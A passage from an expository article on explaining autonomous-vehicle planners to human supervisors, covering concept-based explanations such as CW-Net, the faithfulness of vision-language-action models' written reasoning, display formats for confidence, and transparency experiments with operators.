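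She would do better to change the model than the plan. If she enters the closure and rescores the same route, a large drop means the planner hadn't accounted for the closure. If the route crosses the bridge and the score stays at 0.8, something else is wrong, perhaps with the map or the way she entered the closure. If the model had already included the closure, the planner would presumably have avoided the bridge.

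### Which decisions leave time to ask?

These explanations suit a supervisor who approves trips in advance. She can postpone the trip, negotiate the deadline, lighten the load or ask for another route, and waiting a few minutes for the computation won't matter much. A remote operator whose ground robot has stopped at an obstacle can also try relaxing a constraint, though she needs to know which constraints are there for safety.

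Operators can do much less of this while a vehicle is moving. Brandão and colleagues say that specifying alternative movements by hand would be unsuitable for fast-paced missions. A safety driver can't propose a trajectory and wait for a comparison, so the software would have to prepare answers before the trip, for example by marking a junction where fog would bring the score below the threshold. The remote operator of a fixed-wing drone could also have a few prepared answers, such as how much wind would make it unwise to continue to the fourth target. Those answers are based on the planner's predictions of battery level and position, so the software has to recompute them if the flight goes differently.

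## Can a planner score its plans in terms people understand?

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations both explain a finished planner by rescoring altered versions of a trip. This takes too long for a safety driver, and a fast surrogate model may give reasons that don't match how the planner computed its score. Engineers can instead build the explanation into the planner, so that it outputs reasons along with the trajectory. A concept-based explanation gives those reasons as situations a person recognises, such as "close to cyclist", rather than as raw measurements.

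Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have tried this on a real car with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026. The two versions report different user studies.

### Putting concepts in the planner's path

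The neural network in Motional's planner, one of the learned planners described earlier, encodes the candidate trajectories as long lists of numbers, and a final layer turns the encoding into scores. The numbers in the encoding are unlabeled, so an engineer who reads them can't tell why braking scored higher than driving on.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. The first, called the concept layer, turns the encoding into a probability for each situation on a fixed list, for example 90 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 3 per cent for "close to cyclist". The second scores the trajectories using only those probabilities. A display in the car shows the same probabilities, which require no extra simulations.

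Training leaves the encoding layers unchanged ("frozen") and adjusts only the two new layers. The concept layer learns from labelled driving scenes (130 million, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). The final layer learns to imitate the original planner's driving.

The final layer's only inputs are the concept probabilities, so anything that changes the scores has to change one of those probabilities first. This is called faithfulness by construction because it follows from how the engineers connected the layers. It also lets them test an explanation. If the car stops while the display shows 90 per cent for a stopped vehicle, an engineer can set that probability to zero, run the final layer again and see whether the car would still stop. The same edit to a surrogate would change the surrogate's prediction but not the planner's scores.

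The researchers also used a parallel version, in which the concept layer reads the encoding but the original final layer still chooses the trajectory. This leaves the driving unchanged, but it no longer guarantees that the concepts explain the planner's choice. The concept layer might correctly identify parked cars nearby while the planner brakes for something else.

In the main version, the guarantee covers the wrapped planner, a new planner that imitates the old one. The imitation seems close. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) puts the difference in driving ability between CW-Net and top driving algorithms at less than 1 per cent. But an average can hide a few bad scenes. If the wrapped planner matched the original in 995 of 1,000 scenes and failed completely in the other five, its average would be only half a per cent lower. A company would want to examine the scenes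 where the two planners choose differently.

### Three puzzling stops

The researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an older, experimental planner that Tomov says had "notable gaps". This was a sensible choice, because a planner without gaps would have given the driver few false beliefs to correct. But the tests don't show how common such gaps are in the cars Motional runs today.

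In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver concluded that the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" as the reason, although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped again. This would have refuted the driver's theory even without the display, but the display provided a better one, which few people would have thought of while looking at an empty road. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the data Motional used to train the planner.

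In the cyclist test, the car stopped whenever it approached the cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed a low probability for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious.

Later analysis justified the caution. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to use information about cyclists, as The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains. The planner chose trajectories that would have caused a collision, and a backup braking system overrode them. This is a strong argument for explaining plans as well as watching behaviour, because each successful stop would have given the driver more reason to trust a planner that ignored cyclists.

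A low figure is equally consistent with a planner that never receives cyclist data and a concept layer that is bad at recognising cyclists. The driver had reason to be careful either way, but the engineers couldn't tell from the display which fault it was and needed the later analysis to find out.

The display also did not explain the stop. In the cyclist test, a system outside CW-Net braked the car, so no concept on the screen could have been the reason. Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it" is true only when the planner chose to brake. An operator's display should show when a backup system has overridden the plan, because the planner's reasons no longer apply to what the vehicle is doing.

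The car also stopped near parked cars. Kenny and colleagues used the parallel version for that test, so the concepts on the display didn't affect the choice of trajectory. The concepts may well have matched the real reason the car stopped, but the way the layers were connected doesn't guarantee it.

In the cone and cyclist tests, the car repeated the same behaviour, so the driver had time to form a theory, read the display and revise the theory. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that the researchers say production displays must avoid distraction. A safety driver with a second or two to act won't be comparing percentages, but she may still learn something on one run that helps on the next, such as when to slow down near cyclists.

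### What the percentages measure

A display that reads "close to cyclist: 90%" describes the present situation, as a perception score does. It doesn't forecast how the plan will turn out, even though it looks a lot like a confidence score of 0.9.

A supervisor who is used to confidence scores will expect a low number to indicate a problem, but with concept scores a high number can indicate one too. The worrying score was high in the cone test and low in the cyclist test, and the driver could tell this only by comparing the scores with the road. A remote operator with a poor video link would see a high score for a stopped vehicle and might reasonably believe it.

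The trajectory scores only rank the candidates, so they don't supply the missing forecast. To explain the clinic van's confidence of 0.45 in this way, designers would have to put a concept layer in front of the software that predicts punctuality, and train that software on the results of real or simulated trips. The screen might then show "merging in poor visibility: 70%" next to the 0.45.

### When the label doesn't match the road

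The preprint reports an accuracy of 54 per cent for the concept layer. The layer flagged 77 per cent of the concepts that applied (its recall), but only 23 per cent of the concepts it flagged did apply (its precision).

Suppose one concept had exactly these figures. It would be present in about 164 of every 1,000 scenes.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer reports it | 126 | 422 |
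| Layer doesn't report it | 38 | 414 |

This layer is right in 540 scenes, fewer than the 836 a layer would get right by never reporting the concept. Its reports still contain some information, because the concept is present in 23 per cent of the scenes where the layer reports it and in only 8 per cent of the others. That may be enough to make an engineer look again at a recording. On a live display, the concept would be lit in more than half of all scenes, and a driver would probably soon stop looking at it.

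The *Nature* version may do better. MIT News says the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but gives no error rates. The Rundown says the paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

A label can be wrong about the road and still accurately reflect what the planner is responding to. The phantom vehicle near the cone would usually count as an error, because the road was empty, but it was the most useful thing on the display because it pointed to the planner's reason for stopping. If engineers improved precision by filtering out concepts the cameras couldn't confirm, the driver would no longer see the phantom vehicle, but the car would still stop for it.

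### How much work do the named concepts do?

It is odd that a planner can drive nearly as well as the best when most of its concept reports are false. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the driving comparison and the error rates come from different versions of the paper. A likely explanation, which also matters for the guarantee, is that the final layer uses the exact probabilities and does not have to treat a concept as simply present or absent. It can respond differently to 62 and 64 per cent, and it can rely heavily on a concept at 2 per cent that a person would ignore.

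Suppose the final layer brakes whenever

0.5 × P(stopped vehicle) + 40 × P(cyclist)

is above 0.7, and the display shows 90 per cent for the stopped vehicle and 2 per cent for the cyclist. The sum is 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25, so the car brakes. Nearly everyone would say it braked for the stopped vehicle. But with that probability at zero, the sum is still 0.80 and the car still brakes. With the cyclist's 2 per cent at zero, the sum falls to 0.45 and the car drives on. Every number that affected the decision was on the screen, and the obvious reading of them was wrong.

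Rountree, Verma and colleagues, including Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net paper, tested for this problem in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026). They trained new CW-Nets for two simulated tasks, following another aircraft and driving a car round a track. They then swapped concept values between similar cases, one concept or one pair of rival concepts at a time, and measured how far the controls moved. If the explanations were faithful in the sense a driver would assume, the concepts that applied to the situation (the active ones) would account for nearly all of the movement.

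| Share of the effect from active concepts | Aircraft | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if all concepts mattered equally | 50% | 33% |
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| New design (CCW-Net), ordinary training | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| New design, trained for faithfulness | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The CW-Nets did no better than chance, although they recognised the concepts with 91 and 98 per cent accuracy on the aircraft's two pairs and 90 per cent in the racing game. A pilot who saw "climb" on the display would usually have been right to think that the aircraft was climbing, but wrong to think that "climb" mainly determined the controls.

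These planners differed from Motional's and had only three or four concepts each, so the figures may not apply to the robotaxi. But Rountree and colleagues used the CW-Net architecture, which is the basis for the claim of faithfulness. The architecture guarantees that the whole set of probabilities determines the scores, but not that the largest probability is the main reason for them.

The new design gets closer to that. When a concept is absent, its representation shrinks towards zero, and so does its contribution to the output. Extra terms in the training penalise any remaining effect from absent concepts and require the active concepts together to reproduce the expert's action. Most of the gain came from the design, and the extra terms added 6 percentage points for the aircraft and 2 for the car.

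In the aircraft task, the new design gave better explanations and followed the expert about as closely as CW-Net did. In the racing game, its error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, though both got the car round the track. Perhaps CW-Net steered more precisely because it used supposedly absent concepts to pass on extra detail about the road. The new design also did this to some extent, as the "straight" concept still accounted for 25 per cent of the effect on left-hand bends.

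To uncover the problem, engineers have to change the concept values and see what the planner does. Checking the labels against the road won't reveal it. When Rountree and colleagues made 10 per cent of the training labels wrong in one set of aircraft runs, the active concepts' share of the effect fell from 97 to 72 per cent, but concept accuracy hardly changed.

### Situations that aren't on the list

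The display can show only the situations its designers listed. If they had not included traffic cones, the display could not have confirmed the safety driver's theory about the cone, even if the theory had been right.

A missing concept can also distort the ones that remain. Suppose the original planner slows down for flood water and the list has no concept for water. The wrapped planner must either stop slowing down for water or use another concept to trigger the slowdown, in which case the driver will see a wrong explanation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". In the aircraft task, removing one of the four concepts lowered the active concepts' share of the effect from 97 per cent to between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on which one was missing.

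Adding a concept to the list doesn't give the planner information about it. The display included a cyclist concept, but that concept depended on the encoding from a planner that took no cyclist data. At best, the concept layer could have guessed from indirect signs, such as the kind of road. Showing a low percentage was misleading because it looked like a judgement that no cyclist was near. If the engineers had known about the missing data, they could have written "Cyclists: not used by this planner" before the car left the garage, which would have been more informative to the driver.

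### Did people predict the car better?

In the preprint's online study of 120 participants, average agreement with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is large, but it concerns what people believed about a stop, and a safety driver also needs to know what the car will do next.

The *Nature* version tested whether the concepts improved people's predictions. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 people without that expertise. Another analysed results from 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events. Comparing them with speed and steering is fairer than comparing them with no information, since almost any relevant information might help. Neither study shows whether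 a driver would take over in time or whether crashes would fall.

The 99-person study is also limited because a person was driving the car when the researchers recorded its public-road scenes, so the planner's concepts can't have caused the car's movements in them. The concepts may have helped participants simply by describing the road. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" can guess that almost any driver, human or machine, will brake. That is useful, but a label taken straight from the perception system might help just as much, without a special planner.

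Kenny and colleagues also prepared a fourth case for the preprint but dropped it because the concept on the display turned out not to be the cause of the car's behaviour. The explanation had still swayed participants, who had no way to check it, much like the people in the study by Conlon and colleagues who followed randomly chosen labels. The drop in agreement from 5.46 to 3.37 was an improvement because the explanations in the remaining cases were correct, and the researchers had to establish that themselves.

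## Should the explanation be a number, a chart or a sentence?

A confidence score can be correct but displayed in a form that leaves out information the supervisor needs. For example, on the clinic van's Route A, eight of ten simulated runs arrive 10 minutes early and the other two arrive 20 minutes late. A screen could show these results in at least five ways.

| Format | On the screen | What it keeps | What it drops |
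|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% chance of arriving within 60 minutes" | The figure to compare with her break-even point | How late the late runs are, and why |
| Label | "Good" | A rough ranking | The figure, and usually the deadline |
| Frequency | "8 of 10 simulated runs arrive on time" | The same rate, and the number of runs behind it | How late the late runs are, and why |
| Distribution | A bar chart of arrival times with a line at 60 minutes | The size of the delays, and the effect of moving the deadline | Why the late runs are late |
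| Sentence | "Likely to be on time unless traffic backs up at the roadworks" | A cause | The figure, and the size of the delay |

On Route B the late runs are only 5 minutes late, but the percentage and the frequency would be the same as for Route A. The chart shows the difference, though it takes longer to read. The frequency is slightly better than the percentage because 8 runs out of 10 is visibly weaker evidence than 320 out of 400, though both are 80%. The frequency has to include the word "simulated", or the operator may think the van has made the trip ten times.

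### Labels need stated thresholds

None of the four boundaries on the ground-robot scale described earlier is where the supervisor's decision changes. On that scale, a score between 0.6 and 0.75 is "good" and anything higher is "very good". With an ordinary load, she should hold the van at 0.65 and send it at 0.71, but both scores are "good". With the load of blood, she should hold it at 0.78 and send it at 0.95, but both are "very good".

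The label also depends on which score the designers use. On the drone's scale, Route A is "good" with the margin version of outcome assessment (0.33) and "very good" with the odds version (0.6).

Words in a sentence have the same problem. In an example from *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022), the software turns a probability of 0.75 into "likely" and one of 0.6 into "probably". I doubt many readers could guess which word stands for the higher number. Printing the range next to the word, as in "good (60–75%)", fixes most of this. Moving the boundary to the break-even point would be better still, but the software would then need the cost of a late delivery, which changes with the load.

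### Letting the operator open up the label

The supervisor doesn't need all five formats at once. In 2020, McGinley and Ahmed proposed a display that starts with simple ratings for outcome assessment and solver quality and lets the operator "drill down" into them. Their example is a lunar rover that has to collect rock samples without getting stuck, getting damaged or running out of fuel.

One panel of their prototype shows the estimated distribution of the rover's total reward, with several possible standards marked on it, so the operator can see how the reported confidence would change if she raised or lowered the standard. A map next to it shows what the rover would do at different points along the distribution. An operator can understand a path that ends in a crater without explanation, but a total reward of −200 has to be explained. The clinic's supervisor could select the two late runs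 and see that both were delayed half an hour at the same junction.

McGinley and Ahmed expected the extra detail to raise both people's task scores and their reported trust. An operator who had seen the boulders that caused a low rating might lose less trust in the rover when it failed. They planned to reuse the doughnut truck's scoring and to record which parts of the screen people used. That record would be useful because the extra detail can only improve the decisions of people who look at it.

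Their paper only proposes the study, which doesn't seem to have led to published results. Two years later, Conlon and colleagues tested reports of outcome assessment in the robot-driving experiment described earlier, but those reports were one-line labels. The case for drilling down therefore still rests mostly on argument. I find that argument convincing for a supervisor who approves trips in advance, because she can ignore the detail on an easy trip and has time to read it on a hard one.

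### What people wanted beside the success rate

Research on household robots gives some idea of what people might look for behind a label. In the online part of *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, the researchers recruited 112 people and kept the answers of 101. Each participant judged 16 tasks performed by robot arms, such as taking a can out of a refrigerator. Before each task, the screen could show up to four pieces of information:

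- the robot's estimated success rate;
- its most likely way of failing;
- its actual success rate on a similar task;
- an actual failure on a similar task.

There are 16 possible combinations, including none at all, and everyone saw each combination once. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate. The "estimates" were actually test results, so they were more accurate than a working robot's would be.

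Participants read the success rate much as roboticists intend. The higher it was, the more they trusted the robot to do the task alone and the more comfortable they felt having it do the task at home. But when they reported the highest confidence, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent, or nearly one failure in four attempts.

The estimated rate was also the only one of the four that made people's predictions more accurate. Those who saw it were right 61.9 per cent of the time, but the robots succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. The researchers inferred the predictions from a question about confidence and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may have lowered their measured accuracy.

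Afterwards, 84 per cent of participants called the success rate on similar tasks useful, compared with 79 per cent for the robot's own estimate. Descriptions of real failures were useful to 71 per cent, and descriptions of estimated failures to 63 per cent. When asked what else would help, 38 people wanted more of the same kinds of information. Others wanted to know how badly the robot might fail, whether it could recover and how fast it worked. Another 14 people, who watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf, gave similar answers but worried more about damage, with one thinking of a can landing on a tiled floor.

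Failure descriptions didn't make participants more comfortable with the robot, and there is no reason they should. They are useful because they help people prepare for a specific failure. "May arrive 20 minutes late" and "may stop in the ambulance bay" call for different precautions, even if each has a 20 per cent probability.

A record of similar trips, such as "on time on 41 of 50 wet afternoons", doesn't depend on the world model, so the van's supervisor could also use it to check the simulations, which she can't do with the planner's score. Nineteen participants pointed out that such a record helps only if the tasks really are similar. The study presented everything as text, so it can't show whether a chart would have worked better.

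### How software writes the sentence

The most predictable way to produce a sentence is to fill in a template. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues built a system called XAVI that does this for a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight. XAVI uses the futures that the planner has already simulated to find the most likely result of going straight. It then identifies which part of the reward would have changed most and which other vehicles influenced the choice. Grammar rules turn these results into a sentence, which might say that going straight would likely have been slower because the vehicle ahead was probably about to change lanes and turn off.

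XAVI fills the blanks in its sentences from the planner's own search, so it is unlikely to invent a reason, but it can miss the important one. In one test scene, going straight led to a delay in some simulations and a collision in others. XAVI gave the same cause for both, that the other vehicle changed lanes and then turned off. The delay happened because that vehicle slowed down to turn, and the collision happened because it cut in. XAVI can name only whole manoeuvres, so it couldn't make this distinction. The researchers tested it on two simulated scenes and left a user study for later.

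Software can also put a decision tree into words, as Gavriilidis and colleagues did for their uncrewed vessels. They interviewed an expert on the vessels' software and sketched the software's decisions as a tree, then trained a surrogate tree on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. For each prediction, their system passes the vessel's behaviour and its apparent cause to a program that turns them into a sentence. The sentence is just as fluent when the tree is wrong, as it was in the survey scene described earlier, so the operator can't detect the error from the wording.

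A language model can answer questions that nobody wrote a template for, but it may make up the answer. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) have the model run experiments before answering. Their system, AXIS, gives a language model a record of the traffic and the user's question. The model can then use a driving simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, or change how one behaves from a chosen moment onward. It can also look up what a vehicle was doing. It drafts an explanation after each simulation and can repeat the process for up to ten rounds.

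The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios had normal traffic, two had another vehicle behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Another language model graded each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. The average grade for correctness rose with all five models, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points. The paper reports this as a rise of 7.67 to 17.83 per cent, but its table implies about 7 to 21 per cent.

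These gains are probably overstated. For each question, the researchers reported the AXIS draft with the best combined grades for correctness and preference, while a model without the simulator had a single attempt. An operator has nobody who knows the right answer to pick the best draft for her. In addition, the grader was a machine. The explanations helped it predict a vehicle's goal with four of the five models, but the next action with only two.

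AXIS explains why vehicles act as they do. To explain the van's score, a language model would need commands such as "remove the roadworks", and the planner would have to rescore the trip after each one. The model could then describe differences the simulations actually produced. Ordinary code should probably still insert the numbers, because a language model can misreport a result it has just received.

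### Planners that write out their reasons

Some recent planners generate their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, and produces text and a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced one that writes a short "chain of causation", linking a driving decision to its causes, before it generates the trajectory. The trajectory may not depend on this text, even though giving the reason before the action makes it look like an ideal explanation.

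According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that generates the trajectory has access to the model's internal representations of the written reason, the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt. It could therefore produce a good path without using the reason. In CW-Net, by contrast, everything that affected the scores had to pass through the concept layer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some other models produce text and trajectory side by side from the same images, so the text may only justify the action after the fact.

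Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. Over three seconds of simulated driving, the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100, and one that didn't scored 92.6. A model with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. When the researchers removed the information about the car's own motion and navigation goal, the score fell to 79.2.

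They also replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The score hardly changed, at 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for going left but then planned a path to the right. Three seconds is a short test, though, and a car's current speed and direction largely determine where it will be by then, so reasoning can add little.

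The results vary more across models that other teams have released. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four such models and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, then compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" went that way. The table shows the three models they tested on the same set of real driving events.

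| Model | Trajectory goes the way the text states | Effect of changing the decision in the text, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 1–10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 2–15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 14–19% |

AutoVLA's text describes its turns well but has little influence on them. The text and the turns probably both follow from the driving instructions the model receives. Deleting the text moved the trajectory much more than changing its meaning did, so AutoVLA seems to need some text but not to depend much on what it means. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence, but it predicts left or right no better than chance. Part of that mismatch may come from the measure, which uses the side where the trajectory ends, so a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still counts as going right.

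A small effect in the last column isn't a sign of bad driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and the edited text describes a clear road, the planner should follow the cameras. But in that case the text didn't decide the trajectory, and an operator shouldn't read it as the reason for the vehicle's choice.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove objects that the text had named. The models' new text stopped mentioning the missing objects, which is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the scene. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new text.

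Good answers about a scene don't guarantee good driving either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what was causing a car's behaviour and what would change it. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, when guessing would get about 46. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the size of the errors in the predicted trajectories (−0.1). The correlation is across models, so it can't show whether any particular model acts on its own text. In a more direct test on a single scene, the researchers swapped in contradictory reasoning, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory didn't move. The much larger test by Manalu and colleagues did find some movement.

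Training can make the text and the trajectory agree more often. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and its actions by 37 per cent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) reward a model when each step fits the next, from the scene description to the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. Their method scored 4 per cent higher on their measure of faithfulness than the best existing method of aligning reasoning with action, and 18 per cent higher than training on trajectory error.

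As they acknowledge, that measure checks only for consistency. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model can write an explanation that matches its path even if it computed the path some other way. AutoVLA's turns seem to be an example of this.

### When the sentence is wrong

Wrong explanations can also change what people think of the driving. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a sudden lane change ahead. Each participant saw nine situations, each with three versions of the explanation, which the car gave aloud and on its dashboard. One version was accurate, such as saying that the car was braking for a pedestrian. Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist. In the third, both were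 wrong, so the car said it was merging right for a cyclist while it braked for the pedestrian. The driving was identical in all three versions, and the researchers dropped three situations in which it turned out to be imperfect.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
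| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Some of the explanations that got the action wrong described a manoeuvre that would have caused an accident. These explanations lowered both satisfaction and confidence in the driving by nearly another half point.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell when the driving hadn't changed. I think the participants were fairly sensible. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the pedestrian, and that could matter on the next street even if it braked correctly on this one. Or the planner may have had everything right, and only the software that writes the sentences made a mistake. A passenger can't tell these faults apart, and neither can an operator unless the screen also shows what the planner received.

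The participants, whose average age was under 24, watched videos as imaginary passengers, so their choice to take control was a stated preference. Seeing the same situation three times with different explanations may also have made the errors stand out. The participants could see the pedestrian, whereas a supervisor who approves a trip from a control room has no such view. A wrong sentence might not lower her confidence at all, and she might act on it.

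## Do explanations help operators more than the score alone does?

Suppose the clinic company has room on the supervisor's screen for one more item beside the van's route. It could add a confidence score or an explanation of why the planner chose that route. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested both, mostly on students supervising simulated vehicles. They call the amount of explanation on a display its transparency.

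### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the model into three levels. Level 1 covers the automation's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its predicted outcomes, its likelihood of success and the uncertainty in both.

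For the van, level 1 would be "deliver to the clinic within 60 minutes, over the bridge". Level 2 might add "shortest route, allowing for fog and roadworks". Level 3 would be the predicted arrival time and the confidence score of 0.8.

A confidence score is therefore already level 3 information. An experiment that goes from level 1 to all three levels may add a score and an explanation together, and if it does, we can't tell from its results which of them helped. The levels also don't have to come in order. Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, and a screen with a route and a score provides both.

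Transparency need not raise trust in every case, because people should trust the automation less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. A better test of transparency is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### Measuring good and bad decisions

When an operator can only accept or reject a recommendation, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
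|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | Hit | False alarm (misuse) |
| She rejects it | Miss (disuse) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of right advice that she accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that she rejects. Someone who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100 per cent and a correct rejection rate of zero, so neither figure means much without the other. (Chen and colleagues list a fifth outcome, in which the operator overrides wrong advice but replaces it with another bad plan. That can't happen when there are only two plans and one is right.)

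Two further measures combine the rates. Sensitivity shows how well she tells right advice from wrong, and bias shows how far she leans towards accepting:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that an operator accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative bias means that the operator leans towards accepting advice. An operator who accepts 90 per cent of both right and wrong advice has a sensitivity of 0 and a bias of −1.28. One who accepts 91 per cent of right advice and 27 per cent of wrong advice has a sensitivity of 1.95 and a bias of −0.36.

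### Two hundred missions

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the experiment that best separates explanations from confidence. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. The importance of these three factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures.

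Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

Every student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a full one. The basic display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted time, fuel and visibility. The full display added bar charts of the scores it had calculated for each vehicle, with symbols for the conditions it had included. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the two. The researchers also put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, to stop students from rejecting a plan as soon as they saw any error.

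About half of the students also saw each mission labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". The researchers had told them that the labels meant 60 and 90 per cent respectively. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label | 85% | 72% | 82 |
| Basic, with label | 87% | 72% | 83 |
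| Full, no label | 91% | 73% | 87 |
| Full, with label | 91% | 73% | 87 |

The full display raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions by about a second, and lowered reported workload. The labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures or on trust.

The students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender, so its advice seems to have added almost nothing when they used the basic display. They did better with the full display than in practice, and much better than the Recommender.

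But the full display didn't help the students catch more bad advice. They still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100 missions, and their bias towards agreeing grew. If that bias alone had raised their hit rate from 85 to 91 per cent, their correct rejections would have fallen from 72 to about 61 per cent. The extra information also helped them recognise good advice.

Whether that is the improvement an operator needs depends on what each kind of mistake costs her. At the clinic's first set of prices, holding a van that would have been on time costs 15, and sending one that turns out late costs 35. The full display reduced unnecessary holds, the less expensive mistake.

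### Why did the labels make so little difference?

The published breakdown of the labels adds up to 100 missions, so it presumably describes each half of the experiment.

| Label | Right advice | Wrong advice | Correct if she always accepts | Students' actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 90% | 88% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 60% | 82% |

Someone who had only the label should always accept the advice, because even "somewhat confident" advice was right more than half the time. She would get 75 missions in 100 right, the same number as without labels. If she rejected all "somewhat confident" advice, she would get only 65 right: 45 by accepting the other advice and 20 by rejecting advice that was wrong.

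The students could check the advice against the map as well as read the label. That could make the labels useful, because it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before rejecting advice that is 90 per cent reliable. But even a perfectly rational decision-maker with the students' average sensitivity (about 2) would improve only from about 87 per cent correct without the labels to 89 per cent with them. An experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily miss a difference of that size.

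The students did use the labels. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted more of its right advice (91 per cent, compared with 87) and rejected less of its wrong advice (64 per cent, compared with 74). They also decided about 1.7 seconds faster. Their bias moved in the correct direction, from −0.23 to −0.53, but only about a third as far as the rational decision-maker's would have. That comparison is rough because each student saw only five wrong recommendations per 100 missions with the higher label. The students' extra caution on one half of the missions roughly cancelled out their extra agreement on the other half.

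The same labels would have been much more useful with different payoffs. The van's break-even point is 70 per cent, between the two labels. Suppose half of its plans are labelled 60 per cent and half 90 per cent, and the supervisor has no other information. Without the labels, her best policy is to send the van every time, which loses 2.5 on average. With them, she can send it at 90 per cent and hold it at 60, and her average loss falls to zero. The students' result is therefore weak evidence against confidence scores for a supervisor for whom one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

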